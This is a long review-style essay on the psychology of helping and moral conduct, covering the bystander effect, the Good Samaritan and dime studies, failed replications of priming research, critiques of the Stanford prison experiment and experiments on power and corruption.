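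Ng and Clifton (2026), in *Bystander effect emerges from individual psychological prospects*, built a mathematical model to find out whether fear of embarrassment could produce the effect by itself. Suppose a bus passenger wonders whether to offer his seat to a woman who may or may not be pregnant. If each of N people has a chance r of disapproving, the chance that at least one of them disapproves is

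s = 1 − (1 − r)^N

The passenger offers his seat if 1 − s is greater than x times s, where s is the chance that at least one person disapproves and x is the strength of embarrassment relative to the pleasure of approval. If x is 2, he offers it only when s is below one third. Suppose r, the chance that any one person disapproves, is 12 per cent. Then s is about 32 per cent with three people, so he offers his seat, but about 40 per cent with four, so he stays seated. Because x varies from person to person, the share of people who act declines gradually as the crowd grows.

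Ng and Clifton collected 42 studies to compare with the model, but most covered only two or three group sizes, too few to fit a curve. They therefore compared the model informally with three data sets that covered at least six group sizes. It matched restaurant tips and charitable donations quite well and replies to email requests badly. Ng and Clifton acknowledge that diffusion of responsibility would fit many of the data sets too. So they have shown that embarrassment could be enough to cause a bystander effect in awkward but harmless situations, but not that it is the actual cause.

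The model also leaves out any concern for the woman, since the passenger's only reward is the pleasure of having done something people approve of. If he also cared about her comfort, he would get up in somewhat larger crowds, and if he cared enough, he would get up in any crowd. PsyPost's *Gratitude makes people more helpful but it doesn’t overcome the bystander effect* describes an experiment suggesting that kinder feelings increase helping without removing the influence of other people. Participants who felt grateful were more willing to give away points, but their generosity fell with group size by nearly as much as everyone else's.

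*The Bystander Effect in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) reports two experiments in which bystanders reduced people's intentions to help a social robot. Stated intentions to help a robot are weak evidence of what people would do for an injured person, but the result suggests that the hesitation doesn't depend on who needs help.

### How large the effect is

In 1981 Latané and Steve Nida reviewed the first decade or so of experiments. Barleben and O'Mahony report in *Bystander Effect* that people who were alone helped more often than people in groups in 48 of the 56 comparisons. Overall, about 75 per cent of people helped when alone, and fewer than 53 per cent helped when in groups.

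*The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) updated the evidence to 2010. It combined 105 effects from more than 7,700 participants and found an average standardized effect size of g = −0.35, meaning that people helped less when others were present. An effect of this size would reduce a helping rate of 50 per cent to about 35 per cent. The most famous result in this literature, from the seizure experiment, is atypically large. The difference between that experiment's smallest and largest groups is roughly four times the average effect on the same scale.

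Fischer and colleagues also found that the bystander effect was weaker when the situation was dangerous, when an attacker was present, and when the risk of helping was physical. They suggest that people recognize dangerous emergencies faster and that other bystanders can provide physical support. The effect was also weaker when the bystanders knew one another and when the others present were real participants rather than actors instructed to do nothing.

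The British Psychological Society describes an earlier experiment in which Fischer tested the effect of danger directly by staging an attack on a woman. When the attacker was small and skinny, 50 per cent of participants who were alone went to help her, compared with only 6 per cent of those sitting with someone presented as another participant. When he was large and brutish, the figures were 44 and 40 per cent.

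This pattern makes sense if much of the ordinary bystander effect comes from uncertainty and embarrassment, because few people would worry about overreacting to a brutal attack. It also supports the premise, since other people's presence matters least when the need is greatest. But more than half of the participants failed to help the woman against the dangerous man, whether they were alone or with others. Some were presumably afraid, and fear is one of the pressures a robust value has to withstand.

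### Fights caught on camera

Researchers cannot ethically stage a real assault, but they can study those recorded by city cameras. In *Would I Be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues (2019) studied footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Lancaster in England, and Cape Town. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9 per cent of them. The rate did not differ significantly between the three countries, although people consider central Cape Town much less safe than the other two cities. Each additional bystander was associated with a 10 per cent increase in the odds that somebody would intervene.

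This and the laboratory results can both be true, even though they seem to conflict. If a person who is alone helps with probability 0.75, and each person in a group of five helps with probability 0.30, then the victim is slightly more likely to get help from the group, even though each member is much less likely to act. If the five decide independently, the probability that none of them helps is 0.7⁵, or about 0.17, so at least one person helps in about 83 per cent of cases, compared with 75 per cent for the person who is alone.

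Darley and Latané made the same calculation in 1968. If five listeners each had a 31 per cent chance of helping, the victim would have about an 84 per cent chance of getting help by the time his voice cut off, almost the same as the 85 per cent chance with one listener. But he would wait longer, since after 45 seconds about half of the lone listeners had responded and nobody in the largest groups had.

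The calculation fails if bystanders copy one another. If all five did the same thing, the chance of help would be 30 per cent. Stalder (2008), in *Revisiting the issue of safety in numbers*, reanalyzed Latané and Nida's data and found signs of copying. When bystanders knew about each other but were in separate places, a victim had an 89 per cent chance of help with a group present and an 82 per cent chance with one person. When bystanders could see or talk to one another, the group's advantage disappeared. In experiments with real groups, at least one person helped in 51 per cent of pairs, while 61 per cent of people who were alone helped.

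The 89 per cent figure is less reliable than it looks because those experiments usually had one real participant and several imaginary ones. Latané and Nida had to estimate what a whole group would have done, using the same formula and assumption of independence. Stalder found better support in two studies that used real groups and tested online requests for help. As the number of recipients rose, each was less likely to reply, but the person asking was more likely to get an answer.

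Most bystanders to a street conflict don't intervene, even though at least one usually does. Philpot's team counted an average of 16 bystanders and fewer than four interveners per conflict, so more than three quarters of the people present did nothing that the coders recognized as help. Some may have seen that others had the fight under control.

The definition of intervention was also broad. It ranged from pulling an attacker away or standing between the fighters to a calming touch, an open-handed gesture, or comforting the victim. Some of the conflicts were only animated arguments. But the recordings had no sound, so the coders missed anyone who shouted "calm down" or called the police. Comforting the victim hardly affected the total, since it was the only intervention in just 1 of the 85 conflicts the team checked.

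A more serious problem for measuring kindness to strangers is that the coders counted everyone except the two original opponents as a bystander, including the opponents' friends. Liebst, Philpot and colleagues tested the effect of such relationships in *Social relations and presence of others affect bystander intervention*, using footage of 81 assaults in Copenhagen. Somebody intervened in 85 per cent of the assaults, but the odds of intervening were about 20 times higher for people who seemed to know one of those involved. If a stranger had a 10 per cent chance of stepping in, these odds would give a friend a chance of about 69 per cent. The true difference may be smaller, because coders may sometimes have treated stepping in as a sign of friendship.

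The same study supports the bystander effect. Each bystander was less likely to act as the number of bystanders rose, although Liebst and colleagues had expected people to be more willing to intervene in a dangerous situation if others were there to back them up. They suggest that there may have been more helpers than needed, since two or three people can usually stop a fight. The 85 per cent figure includes people who joined in the violence, and friends were also more likely than strangers to do that.

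These studies are correlational, so they can't show whether a larger crowd increases or reduces help. A crowd may be larger because the fighters came with friends, who are the people most likely to intervene. CORDIS, the European Union's research database, describes a new project that will combine 4,000 clips with virtual-reality experiments, which should help separate the effect of crowd size from that of friends being present.

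The footage shows that many people intervene when doing nothing would be easy. In a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, members of the same research group report that intervention was 19 times more likely when the people in a conflict showed aggression than when they did not. More severe violence neither encouraged nor deterred bystanders. Interveners rarely came to harm, and the harm was usually slight, such as a push. But they could not have been sure of that beforehand, so the low risk does not make their help less impressive.

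### Who counts as one of us

People's concern for others may depend on whom they regard as one of their own, which could explain why acquaintances are so much more likely to intervene. Barleben and O'Mahony describe two experiments from 2005 in which Mark Levine and colleagues tested this idea with supporters of the English football club Manchester United. The supporters first wrote an essay and answered questions about their love of the club. As they walked to another building, a jogger fell in front of them and seemed to be hurt. They were much more likely to help if he was wearing a Manchester United shirt than if he was wearing a plain shirt or a shirt from Liverpool, a rival club.

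In the second experiment, the researchers asked Manchester United supporters to think of themselves as football fans more generally. They now helped the jogger in the Liverpool shirt as readily as the one in the United shirt, but were still much less likely to help the one in the plain shirt.

The supporters clearly had some concern for injured people, and a short exercise could extend it to a rival. That is encouraging for anyone who wants to widen people's concern, but less so for anyone who wants to rely on it, because an exercise that stresses what divides people could presumably narrow it again. The jogger in the plain shirt had the same injury as the others but got little help in either experiment. In terms of the premise, these supporters had a caring value whose scope was not robust.

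Group identity can also change the bystander effect. In 2008 Levine and Simon Crowther showed people footage of a man attacking a woman. Women said they would be more likely to intervene if they were with other women, and less likely if they were with men. Men said they were most willing when they were the only man among women. A later experiment on actual helping produced the same pattern. The same number of companions can therefore make a person more or less likely to help, depending on who the companions are.

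### The Good Samaritan study

In the Bible's parable of the Good Samaritan, a priest and a Levite, a kind of temple assistant, walk past a wounded man on the road, and a Samaritan, a religious outsider, stops to look after him. In *From Jerusalem to Jericho*, Darley and Batson (1973) noticed that the priest and the Levite were probably busy men, and wondered whether being in a hurry might explain their conduct better than their character.

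John Darley and Daniel Batson recruited students at Princeton Theological Seminary and analyzed the behavior of 40. Each student prepared a short talk, either on the parable of the Good Samaritan or on jobs for seminary graduates, and then walked to another building to record it. An assistant told some students that they were late, told others to go straight over, and told the rest that they had a few minutes to spare. On the way, each student passed a shabbily dressed man slumped in a doorway with his eyes closed, who coughed twice and groaned.

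Sixteen of the 40 students offered some kind of help, even if only by telling someone about him. The rates were 63 per cent for students with time to spare, 45 per cent for those told to go straight over and 10 per cent for those who were late. Given the totals, these percentages must correspond to 5 of 8, 10 of 22 and 1 of 10 students.

With numbers this small, the true rate behind the 10 per cent figure could be anywhere from below 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. If two more of the late students had stopped, the rate would have tripled. No direct replication appears to have been published, which is surprising for such a famous experiment. Batson's 1978 delivery study is a conceptual replication, and its groups were just as small.

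The sample was also too small to establish the study's best-known irony, that students on their way to talk about the Good Samaritan were no more likely to help than those going to talk about jobs. Of the first group, 53 per cent helped, compared with 29 per cent of the second. The difference was not statistically significant, but an experiment with 40 people could easily miss a real effect of that size. Darley and Batson acknowledged that the first group had tended to help more, but still concluded that thinking about the parable had not increased helping.

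Darley and Batson offered two explanations for the effect of hurry. Almost all the students later mentioned the man as someone who might have needed help, but some said they had not realized this as they passed him. Hurry had apparently narrowed their attention. Others arrived looking anxious, as if they had noticed and decided to keep going. These students were hurrying because the experimenter was relying on them, so Darley and Batson concluded that "conflict, rather than callousness" could explain why they didn't stop.

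The delivery study supports this second explanation, because hurry made little difference when nobody was counting on the participant. A competing duty doesn't fully excuse the seminary students, though. The experimenter would have lost only a few minutes, and asking the man whether he was all right would have taken less than one. The students' compassion may have been real, but if they weighed the two obligations at all, most of those who were late put a small inconvenience to a researcher ahead of a stranger's possible illness.

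But it was unclear whether the man needed help. Darley and Batson designed the scene so that he could appear ill, drunk or even dangerous, and he told anyone who asked that he had taken his medicine and only needed to rest. Some students insisted on taking him for coffee or to the infirmary anyway, while he grew worried that the next participant would arrive.

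## Whether trivial circumstances change moral conduct

Character sceptics prized studies in which people's conduct seemed to depend on circumstances that gave them no reason to act one way or the other. In one, whether people helped a stranger with dropped papers seemed to depend on whether they had just found a dime in a phone booth's coin slot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that it would be odd to cite finding the dime as a justification for helping, or not finding one as a justification for failing to help. By contrast, a seminary student who walks past a groaning man because he is late has a reason, even if it is a poor one.

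Trivial influences would threaten stable values more than temptation does. A cashier who steals when the till is full and the manager is out has let money outweigh honesty. She and her employer can both foresee that danger. She might ask for other work, or come to care enough about honesty to leave the money alone. None of this would help if her honesty depended on how the shop smelled that morning. Her honesty on other days would also be suspect, because the smell would explain it better than any concern for her employer.

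Alfano makes the same distinction. Someone who gives in to temptation still fits the ordinary picture of people as responsive to reasons, but someone who turns unfriendly because a hidden cue made them think of cold does not. Among the influences that seem not to be reasons, "not even bad reasons", he includes sounds, smells, light levels, small changes of mood and the order in which people receive information.

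### The dime in the phone booth

Alice Isen and Paula Levin published the most famous of these studies in 1972. They planted a dime in the coin return of a public phone for some callers and left it empty for others. As each caller left the booth, a woman working with the researchers dropped a folder of papers in the way. Doris gives the results:

| | Helped | Did not help |
|---|---|---|
| Found a dime | 14 | 2 |
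| Found no dime | 1 | 24 |

About 88 per cent of the callers who found a dime helped, compared with 4 per cent of those who didn't. Doris imagines two callers, Jeff, a greedy man who is always scheming to add to his real estate, and Nina, a caring political activist who takes in stray cats. He argues from these figures that Jeff will probably help if he finds a dime, and that Nina very likely won't help if she doesn't find one.

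Isen and Levin saw each caller only once and did not measure how caring anyone was, so they had no direct evidence about people like Nina. Doris's argument therefore depends on the effect being very large. If 88 per cent of callers would help after finding a dime and only 4 per cent would help otherwise, the dime must make the difference for at least 84 per cent of them, and Nina could be unaffected only if she belonged to a small minority. If the figures had been 50 and 40 per cent, the dime might have made the difference for as few as one caller in ten, and most people's helpfulness could have been steady.

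The difference in helping between people who found ten cents and people who didn't is suspiciously large. If willingness to help follows a bell curve, the gap corresponds to a standardized effect size of about 2.9, some eight times the average bystander effect. Finding ten cents would have to change willingness to help about as much as holding a hot pack instead of a cold one changes people's judgments of its temperature, an effect that a later study measured at 2.98.

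Chance is a poor explanation for the result, even though the groups were small. If finding a dime made no difference, a gap this large in favor of the callers who found one would occur in about one in 20 million experiments. But something in the procedure other than the dime may have produced the gap. In a staged accident, for example, an actor who knows which callers found a coin may unintentionally drop the papers closer to them or look at them more hopefully.

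Other researchers soon had doubts. *The Facilitation of Anonymous Helpfulness by a Fortuitous Pleasant Event* (1975) called the result a "massive increase in helpfulness" that would have important implications "if replicated". Gregory Blevins and Terrance Murphy had repeated the paper-dropping study in 1974 and found no relationship between finding a dime and helping.

A second failed replication concerns a different study, in which Levin and Isen (1975) reported that people who found a dime were also more likely to mail a letter that someone seemed to have lost. Weyant and Clark repeated the experiment in *Dimes and Helping* (1976) and found that the dime did not increase mailing. FORRT's database of replications lists theirs as the only attempt, and as a failure, in its entry *Further Studies on the Effect of Feeling Good on Helping*. Their result provides little direct evidence about dropped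 papers, because mailing a letter involves no embarrassed stranger and can wait until later. But if a coin works by putting people in a good mood, it should have increased both kinds of helping.

Sceptics can argue that mood affects helping without relying on the dime study, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points to many other studies that link the two. Much of that evidence is old, however. Alfano complains that Miller's account of character relies on a large number of studies from the 1970s and 1980s, some with as few as 20 people in each group. He suspects that many of the researchers tried several analyses until one worked, or thought of the hypothesis after seeing the data. He thinks this is likely but does not examine the studies one by one. It would be surprising if mood had no effect on helping, but the evidence does not justify assuming that the effect is nearly as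 large as in the phone booth study.

Mood effects also do less to undermine the idea that people act for reasons than they first seem to. The callers who helped presumably did so because a woman had dropped her papers, not because of a dime alone. Mood may change how readily people notice a need, or how much trouble they will take over it, but their concern for the stranger would still be part of the explanation. It would be alarming if that concern were so weak that it almost never moved anyone who hadn't found a coin, but the evidence for that is the 4 per cent figure from a study that did not replicate.

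### Warmth, cleanliness and moral reminders

In the 2000s psychologists reported a new set of subtle influences on moral conduct and judgment. Other teams have since repeated four of the best-known studies with far more people:

| Influence | People in the original | People in the replication | Original result | Replication result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holding a warm pack instead of a cold one | 50 | 813 | 46% kept a reward for themselves after the warm pack, 75% after the cold | No significant effect, with a slight trend the other way |
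| Reading words about cleanliness | 40 | 208 | Milder moral judgments (effect size 0.60) | Almost no difference (0.01) |
| Washing hands after a disgusting film | 43 | 126 | Milder moral judgments (0.85) | Almost no difference (0.01) |
| Recalling the Ten Commandments | 229 | 4,674 | 1.45 fewer problems reported as solved | 0.11 more problems reported as solved |

Lawrence Williams and John Bargh ran the original warmth study in 2008. Participants held a warm or cold therapeutic pack, which they thought they were evaluating, and then chose between a treat for themselves and a gift for a friend. Williams and Bargh believed that physical warmth made people "warmer" toward others without their knowing it. *Replication of "Experiencing Physical Warmth Promotes Interpersonal Warmth"* (Lynott et al., 2014) repeated the study at two American colleges and one British university. At Kenyon College,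 people who had held the warm pack were significantly more likely to choose the treat for themselves, the opposite of the prediction. The other two sites found no significant difference.

In the original study, Williams and Bargh's researcher dealt with participants as they received the packs and might have treated the two groups differently without realizing it. Lynott's team ruled this out by keeping its researchers from knowing who had which pack. The team cautions that its result does not discredit every study of temperature, or every effect of this kind. Choosing between a drink for oneself and a cupcake for a friend is also a very weak test of generosity.

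The cleanliness studies published by Simone Schnall and two colleagues in 2008 concerned judgment rather than conduct. In one, participants unscrambled sentences containing words such as "pure" and "washed", then rated how wrong various actions were. Johnson, Cheung and Donnellan repeated both studies with the original materials and found no effect (*Does Cleanliness Influence Moral Judgments?*, 2014). Schnall objected that the new participants condemned the actions so strongly that their ratings had little room to vary. The replicators answered that this did not explain the missing effect. Even if Schnall was right, an effect that disappears whenever people have firm opinions would hardly threaten their most firmly held values.

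Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely tested whether a moral reminder reduces cheating. They asked students to write down either as many of the Ten Commandments as they could remember or ten books they had read in high school. The students then searched grids of numbers for pairs that added up to ten. Some reported their own scores without handing in their work, so they could exaggerate how many problems they had solved. Among these students, those who had recalled the Commandments claimed an average of 1.45 fewer problems than those who had listed books. In 2018 Bruno Verschuere, Ewout Meijer and colleagues published a replication in which many laboratories followed the same plan. Their main analysis combined results from 19 of them. Given its margin of error, a reminder could have lowered the average claim by at most about 0.09 problems.

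This failure differs from the others because the Commandments should remind people who believe stealing is wrong that they have a reason not to cheat, whereas warmth is no reason to be generous. Sceptics can no longer say that people's honesty depends on what they happened to be thinking about five minutes earlier. But optimists might have hoped that a reminder would lead people who already valued honesty to act on it more.

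### Whether the most troubling effects replicate worst

Alfano concludes from failures like these that the effects that most threaten the idea of people as responsive to reasons are the ones that replicate poorly or not at all. Defenders of virtue could have made this point instead of making virtue untestable. His conclusion fits the evidence on obedience, where the influence is a person giving instructions and the basic finding has held up in many repetitions.

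The claim that finding a coin can turn most people from indifferent to helpful conflicts with so much ordinary experience that it is more likely to be false. This conflict made the experiments attractive to sceptics, but it was also a reason to doubt the results. Small studies produce many surprising results by accident, and journals tend to publish them, which can explain at least part of the pattern.

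Sceptics reply that philosophers should never have relied on single studies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recommends looking for trends in separate lines of evidence, and says that a wide range of findings supports the view that conduct is surprisingly sensitive to situations. This is good advice if the lines of evidence really are separate, but they may share a bias towards publishing positive results. Suppose 200 small teams each test a different trivial influence, none of which has any effect. At the usual 5% significance level, about ten will get a positive result. If only those ten publish, readers will find ten independent studies that all seem to show trivial influences changing conduct. A wide range of evidence helps much more when some of it comes from large studies whose researchers committed in advance to publishing whatever they found.

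Alfano's claim is harder to defend outside priming. He includes framing, the effect of wording on choice, among the effects that the "Many Labs" replication projects undermined. Yet the first of those projects, published in 2014 with more than 6,000 participants, replicated a classic example. Participants chose between two programs to fight a disease expected to kill 600 people. One program would save 200 for certain, and the other offered a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. Most people prefer the certain option when they read that 200 "will be saved", but far fewer do when they read that 400 "will die", even though the outcomes are identical. The effect was smaller than in the original study, but clear. The project's two plainest failures to replicate were both priming effects.

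In *Epistemic Situationism*, Alfano gives a more careful account, though it concerns influences on belief rather than moral conduct. He writes that social pressure and the mental shortcuts that lead people to misjudge probabilities have robust effects, though weaker ones than psychologists first thought. Effects of mood are harder to reproduce, and effects based on bodily metaphors, such as physical warmth standing for friendliness, almost always fail to replicate. The mental shortcuts fit his general conclusion poorly, because a memorable example or an arbitrary number can sway a judgment without providing a good reason for it.

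So some influences that are not reasons do hold up, and the disease problem suggests how they can affect moral choices. Everyone who answers it may care about the 600 people, and the wording changes which program seems to serve that concern better without changing the concern itself. This is less frightening than the phone booth result, where finding a coin appeared to determine whether people felt concern at all, but it still allows someone skilled at phrasing to steer caring people toward a policy they would otherwise reject.

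### Whether responding to reasons makes people good

Alfano thinks the eight features of situations in Rauthmann's research support the ordinary picture of people, because all of them supply reasons. The features are duty, possible deception, potential romantic partners, adversity (which he describes as reacting to blame), enjoyment, anxiety or unpleasantness, chances to use one's intellect, and chances to socialize.

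He says the eight features explain roughly twice as much of the variation in behavior as the five main personality traits, but the ranges he gives, 24 to 74 per cent against 3 to 18, suggest a much bigger advantage. Such figures also depend on who describes the situation. A man who flirted all evening at a party will probably mention, if asked to describe it, that attractive people were there. His description would then predict his behavior very well, partly because the behavior influenced the description.

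The line between reasons and other influences is also less clear than the list suggests. Enjoying a party is a reason to stay. It may also make a guest kinder to the waiter, but it isn't a reason to be kinder. Enjoyment can therefore be a reason for one action and influence another much as finding a dime does, and a figure for how much behavior enjoyment explains doesn't separate the two.

Even when people respond to reasons, they may respond to bad ones. Alfano accepts this, and expects such research to show which temptations people are most prone to and which good reasons they neglect. He cites a 2015 study by Laurent Bègue and colleagues, based on a version of Milgram's experiment, in which more agreeable and more conscientious people were more willing to shock an innocent stranger. These traits are usually welcome, and the participants who had them were probably responding to a real obligation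 to the person in charge, but less dutiful participants would have treated the stranger better.

The poor record of the trivial effects still gives the optimist some practical help. Doris warned that people cannot avoid dangers too subtle to recognize. If warm packs and empty coin slots make little difference, then people can learn to recognize a larger share of the remaining dangers, such as a boss who wants something dishonest done or an expense account that nobody checks. Turner's man who stays away from the holiday home would have a better chance of knowing which situations to avoid.

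The risk of blame and the chance to deceive differ from trivial circumstances because a change in someone's position can alter both at once. An official whom nobody dares to criticize, and whose accounts nobody reads, has lost two ordinary reasons to behave decently. Unless he also cares about the people under him, behaving much worse could be a sensible response to his new situation.

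## Whether assigned roles and power make people cruel or selfish

If power makes ordinary people cruel, the optimist's premise fails for people with great power over others. The best-known evidence that it does is the Stanford prison experiment, which in August 1971 gave one group of college students in California almost complete control over the daily lives of another. The first group decided when the second could eat, sleep and use the toilet, and within a week some were humiliating them for fun. But the researchers did more to produce the cruelty than they reported, and a similar study thirty years later had quite different results.

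### The Stanford prison experiment

*Interpersonal Dynamics in a Simulated Prison*, by Haney, Banks and Zimbardo, describes a study of "prison life" advertised to male students at $15 a day. From 75 applicants, the researchers chose the 24 who seemed most stable, mature and law-abiding, and randomly assigned them to be guards or prisoners. Ten prisoners and eleven guards took part in the end. Zimbardo acted as the prison's superintendent and an undergraduate, David Jaffe, as its warden.

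Local police arrested the prisoners at home and took them away in handcuffs. In the basement of Stanford's psychology building, each prisoner wore a smock without underwear, a chain around one ankle, and a number that replaced his name. The guards had khaki uniforms, batons and mirrored sunglasses, and went home after each eight-hour shift. The researchers forbade violence and otherwise told the guards to keep reasonable order.

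The prisoners rebelled on the second day, and several guards became much harsher after putting down the rebellion. They turned meals and sleep into privileges and stretched the roll calls from ten minutes to several hours. On the fifth night, the guards on one shift made prisoners simulate sodomy. By then the researchers had released five prisoners early, four with severe emotional reactions and one with a rash they thought was psychosomatic. They ended the planned two-week experiment after six days, and most of the guards seemed sorry to stop.

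Craig Haney and his coauthors concluded that the guards' aggression was a "natural" consequence of wearing the uniform and using the power that came with it. Tests before the experiment had found nothing abnormal about the guards and did not predict which of them would be cruel. Yet the team also reported that the guards differed a great deal. At least a third became far more aggressive than the researchers had expected, others were tough but fair, and a few hardly coerced anyone.

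The Stanford prison experiment was poorly designed to test whether assigned roles make people cruel. Every guard had the same briefing, so nobody could separate the effect of being a guard from that of the researchers' instructions. Guards also copied the most hostile member of their shift, so the eleven of them provide much less evidence than eleven people tested separately would. The researchers admitted that their recordings favored dramatic events, and their main figures for the rise in harassment compare only two early roll calls with two late ones.

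### How the researchers coached the guards

Thibault Le Texier, a French researcher, published a book in 2018 based on his search of the experiment's archives. *Rethinking the Nature of Cruelty*, by Haslam, Reicher and Van Bavel, summarizes much of what he found. Zimbardo had told the guards that they could create boredom, some fear and "a sense of powerlessness" in the prisoners. Jaffe then spent five or six hours with the guards and told them to order the prisoners around. Eleven of the prison's 17 rules came directly from an earlier prison study that Jaffe had run. One guard later praised Jaffe's "sado-creative ideas", and another wrote that, after a lenient day, the researchers had told him to be hard on the prisoners.

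Le Texier also found a recording of Jaffe talking to a reluctant guard. The guard said that if it were up to him, he would do nothing and let things cool off. Jaffe answered that every guard had to be a "tough guard" and that the experiment would fail if the guards did. He used "we", "us" or "our" 57 times in the conversation. Alexander Haslam and colleagues argue that the guards became cruel because the researchers persuaded them that harshness served a worthy cause. Haslam and Reicher explain obedience in Milgram's experiments in a similar way.

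The recording is strong evidence that the researchers pushed for harshness, but weaker evidence that this pressure made guards cruel, because the guard on the tape kept resisting. Other guards' statements provide some of the missing evidence. One wrote that he thought the experiment was important and that acting like a guard was part of finding out how people react to oppression. Another recruit dropped out after the briefing because he expected too much harassment.

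Le Texier also argues that the researchers had their conclusions ready in advance. The conversation gives this some support, since Jaffe was already telling the guard that he hoped the study would lead to serious recommendations for prison reform. Many honest scientists hope for a particular result, but these researchers were also running the prison.

Zimbardo replied in *Statement from Philip Zimbardo* that Jaffe's request was mild compared with the pressure on real prison guards, and that nobody had asked for brutality. He pointed out that no guard acted dominant during the first two shifts, and that the rebellion changed this. He also thought the differences among the guards showed that the cruel ones "chose to act on their own initiative". The most notorious guard, whom the prisoners called John Wayne, said afterwards that he had modeled himself on the warden in the film *Cool Hand Luke*.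 Zimbardo answered that the guard's behavior had gone far beyond playing a part.

One incident in the original report supports Zimbardo. A guard kept a prisoner in solitary confinement all night and tried to hide this from the researchers, whom he considered too soft. Someone who only wanted to please them would have had no reason to hide it.

Zimbardo's defense undermines his original explanation, however. If some guards were cruel on their own initiative and others in the same uniform were not, the uniform and its power can't be the whole cause. His claims had also become more modest. By 2007 he was using the experiment to explain corporate fraud, military torture and genocide, according to the University of Melbourne's *The infamous Stanford prison experiment was flawed*, but in his later statement he called it a cautionary tale about what might happen and denied that it showed how guards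 usually behave. Le Texier (2020), in *The SPE Remains Debunked*, answered a further defense by Zimbardo and Haney.

### Who volunteers for a prison study

Random assignment made the guards and prisoners comparable, but the volunteers as a group may still have differed from other students. In *Let's Go Directly to Jail!*, Carnahan and McFarland tested whether an advertisement like Zimbardo's attracts a particular kind of person. They placed two advertisements in university newspapers in Kentucky and Tennessee, each offering male students $70 a day. One asked for volunteers for "a psychological study of prison life" and the other for "a psychological study." After screening out applicants with a history of crime, fighting or mental illness, they had 30 volunteers for the prison study and 61 for the other.

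The prison volunteers scored higher on aggressiveness, authoritarianism, narcissism, willingness to manipulate people, and support for some groups dominating others. They scored lower on empathy and altruism. The differences were modest. The largest, in aggressiveness, was about two thirds of a point on a five-point scale. A statistical model using all seven scores correctly identified which study a man had volunteered for in 80 per cent of cases, while guessing "the ordinary study" every time would have been right in 67 per cent.

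Thomas Carnahan and Sam McFarland acknowledge that they can't know whether the same was true in 1971, or whether their control volunteers would have behaved any better as guards. One clue is that Zimbardo's participants averaged about 4.6 on an old scale of authoritarianism, above the original norm of about 3.8 and close to the 4.7 average of a group of inmates at San Quentin prison. Self-selection can't explain why guards and prisoners behaved so differently, since both came from the same pool of volunteers, but it could help to explain why some guards became cruel so quickly. In a later exchange with Haney and Zimbardo, McFarland and Carnahan argued in *A situation's first powers are attracting volunteers and selecting participants* (2009) that the Stanford experiment neglects how situations attract and select people.

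### Prisons that turned out differently

In 1979 the Australian psychologist Syd Lovibond and two colleagues published a study of simulated prisons with different regimes. When they trained guards to respect prisoners as individuals and include them in decisions, both guards and prisoners were far less hostile than under an authoritarian regime. Zimbardo cites the study as support because it found that hostility came mainly from the regime, not the people. Haslam and colleagues cite it against him because only the authoritarian instructions produced behavior like that in the Stanford prison experiment. Both describe the result correctly, but it favors the critics, since a guard's instructions are part of the regime and Zimbardo's team had claimed that the guards were largely free to make up their own rules.

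In *Rethinking the psychology of tyranny*, Reicher and Haslam (2006) put 15 men in a purpose-built prison for eight days while the BBC filmed. They forbade violence but gave few other instructions, leaving the guards to decide how to treat the prisoners. The guards were uneasy about their authority and never united, while the prisoners united and overthrew them. According to Times Higher Education's *The changing of the guard*, everyone then tried to live as a commune but could not organize it, and by the end they were about to set up a system as harsh as the one they had tried to replace. Reicher and Haslam concluded that tyranny becomes attractive when groups fail and people feel powerless.

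Zimbardo objected that the participants knew their families and colleagues would watch them on television, and that the researchers kept interrupting with tests and contests. The objection is serious, because fear of looking like bullies, rather than concern for the prisoners, could have restrained the guards. But the cameras were still running when the men drifted toward a harsh regime. Whatever restrained the guards, their role and power did not make them cruel.

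The Stanford experiment still shows that some healthy young men, with authority over others and researchers urging them on, will humiliate those people within days. It doesn't show how many people would do the same, or whether they would do it without the urging. For the optimist, the mild guards are at least as important as the cruel ones, because no mild guard stepped in to stop a crueler one. One said that when the other guards' behavior bothered him, he would usually walk out and take another duty. He seems to have cared about the prisoners and didn't mistreat them himself, but he didn't protect them from the other guards.

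### Control over other people's money

A mock prison combines power with uniforms, boredom, fear and roles familiar from films. Economic games remove most of these. In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015), Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues gave some participants complete control over how much real money they and their followers received. A leader could choose a payout that benefited the group, or an antisocial one that increased the leader's own earnings but reduced the group's total. Government Executive (2014) reports that the participants came from a Swiss university and became leaders or followers at random, so the leaders had not sought the job.

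In their first experiment, Samuel Bendahan's team varied leaders' power in two ways, by changing how many followers they had and how much freedom they had in setting payouts. Leaders were more likely to make corrupt choices when they had more followers and, separately, when they had more freedom. The experiment had 478 participants, at most half of them leaders, since every leader had at least one follower.

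These results don't prove that power changed anyone. A leader might have been willing to take most of the pot all along. In a game that offers only an equal split or a slightly unequal one, he looks fairly decent. When the researchers add an option to take most of the pot, he takes it and looks corrupt, although his values haven't changed. More followers can also mean more money to take, so a leader with more power may also face more temptation.

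The second experiment, with 240 participants, is more informative because it followed leaders over time. Leaders who scored higher on honesty beforehand made fewer antisocial choices at first, but they too became more corrupt as they used their power. Leaders with both a lot of power and high testosterone were the most corrupt. Mead (2018) also reports that a position of power increased people's sense of entitlement mainly when they already had high testosterone. These two testosterone findings are less secure than the basic effect of power on leaders' choices, because it takes a large sample to establish an effect that depends on hormone levels.

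### Whether power corrupts or reveals

If power corrupts, people who cared about others before they had it should treat them worse over time, even when their options stay the same. If power instead reveals the values people already had, it does so by removing the outside pressures that made everyone behave alike. Caring people would then stay kind or become kinder, and selfish people would become openly selfish.

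The best-known evidence that power reveals character comes from Katherine DeCelles and colleagues, in *Does Power Corrupt or Enable?* (2012). They measured moral identity, which is how central being caring, fair and honest is to a person's sense of self. Some participants then wrote about a time when they had power, and others wrote about an ordinary day. Everyone could then take between zero and ten points from a shared pool. Points improved a person's chance of winning $100, but if the group took too many, nobody would get anything.

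After writing about an ordinary day, people took about 6.5 points whether their moral identity was strong or weak. After writing about power, those with a weak moral identity took about 7.5 and those with a strong one took about 5.5. So the feeling of power seemed to make some people greedier and others more restrained. The restraint is encouraging, but the two groups were indistinguishable when they had written about an ordinary day. Widespread decency among equals would therefore include people who become greedier when they feel powerful as well as those who become more restrained.

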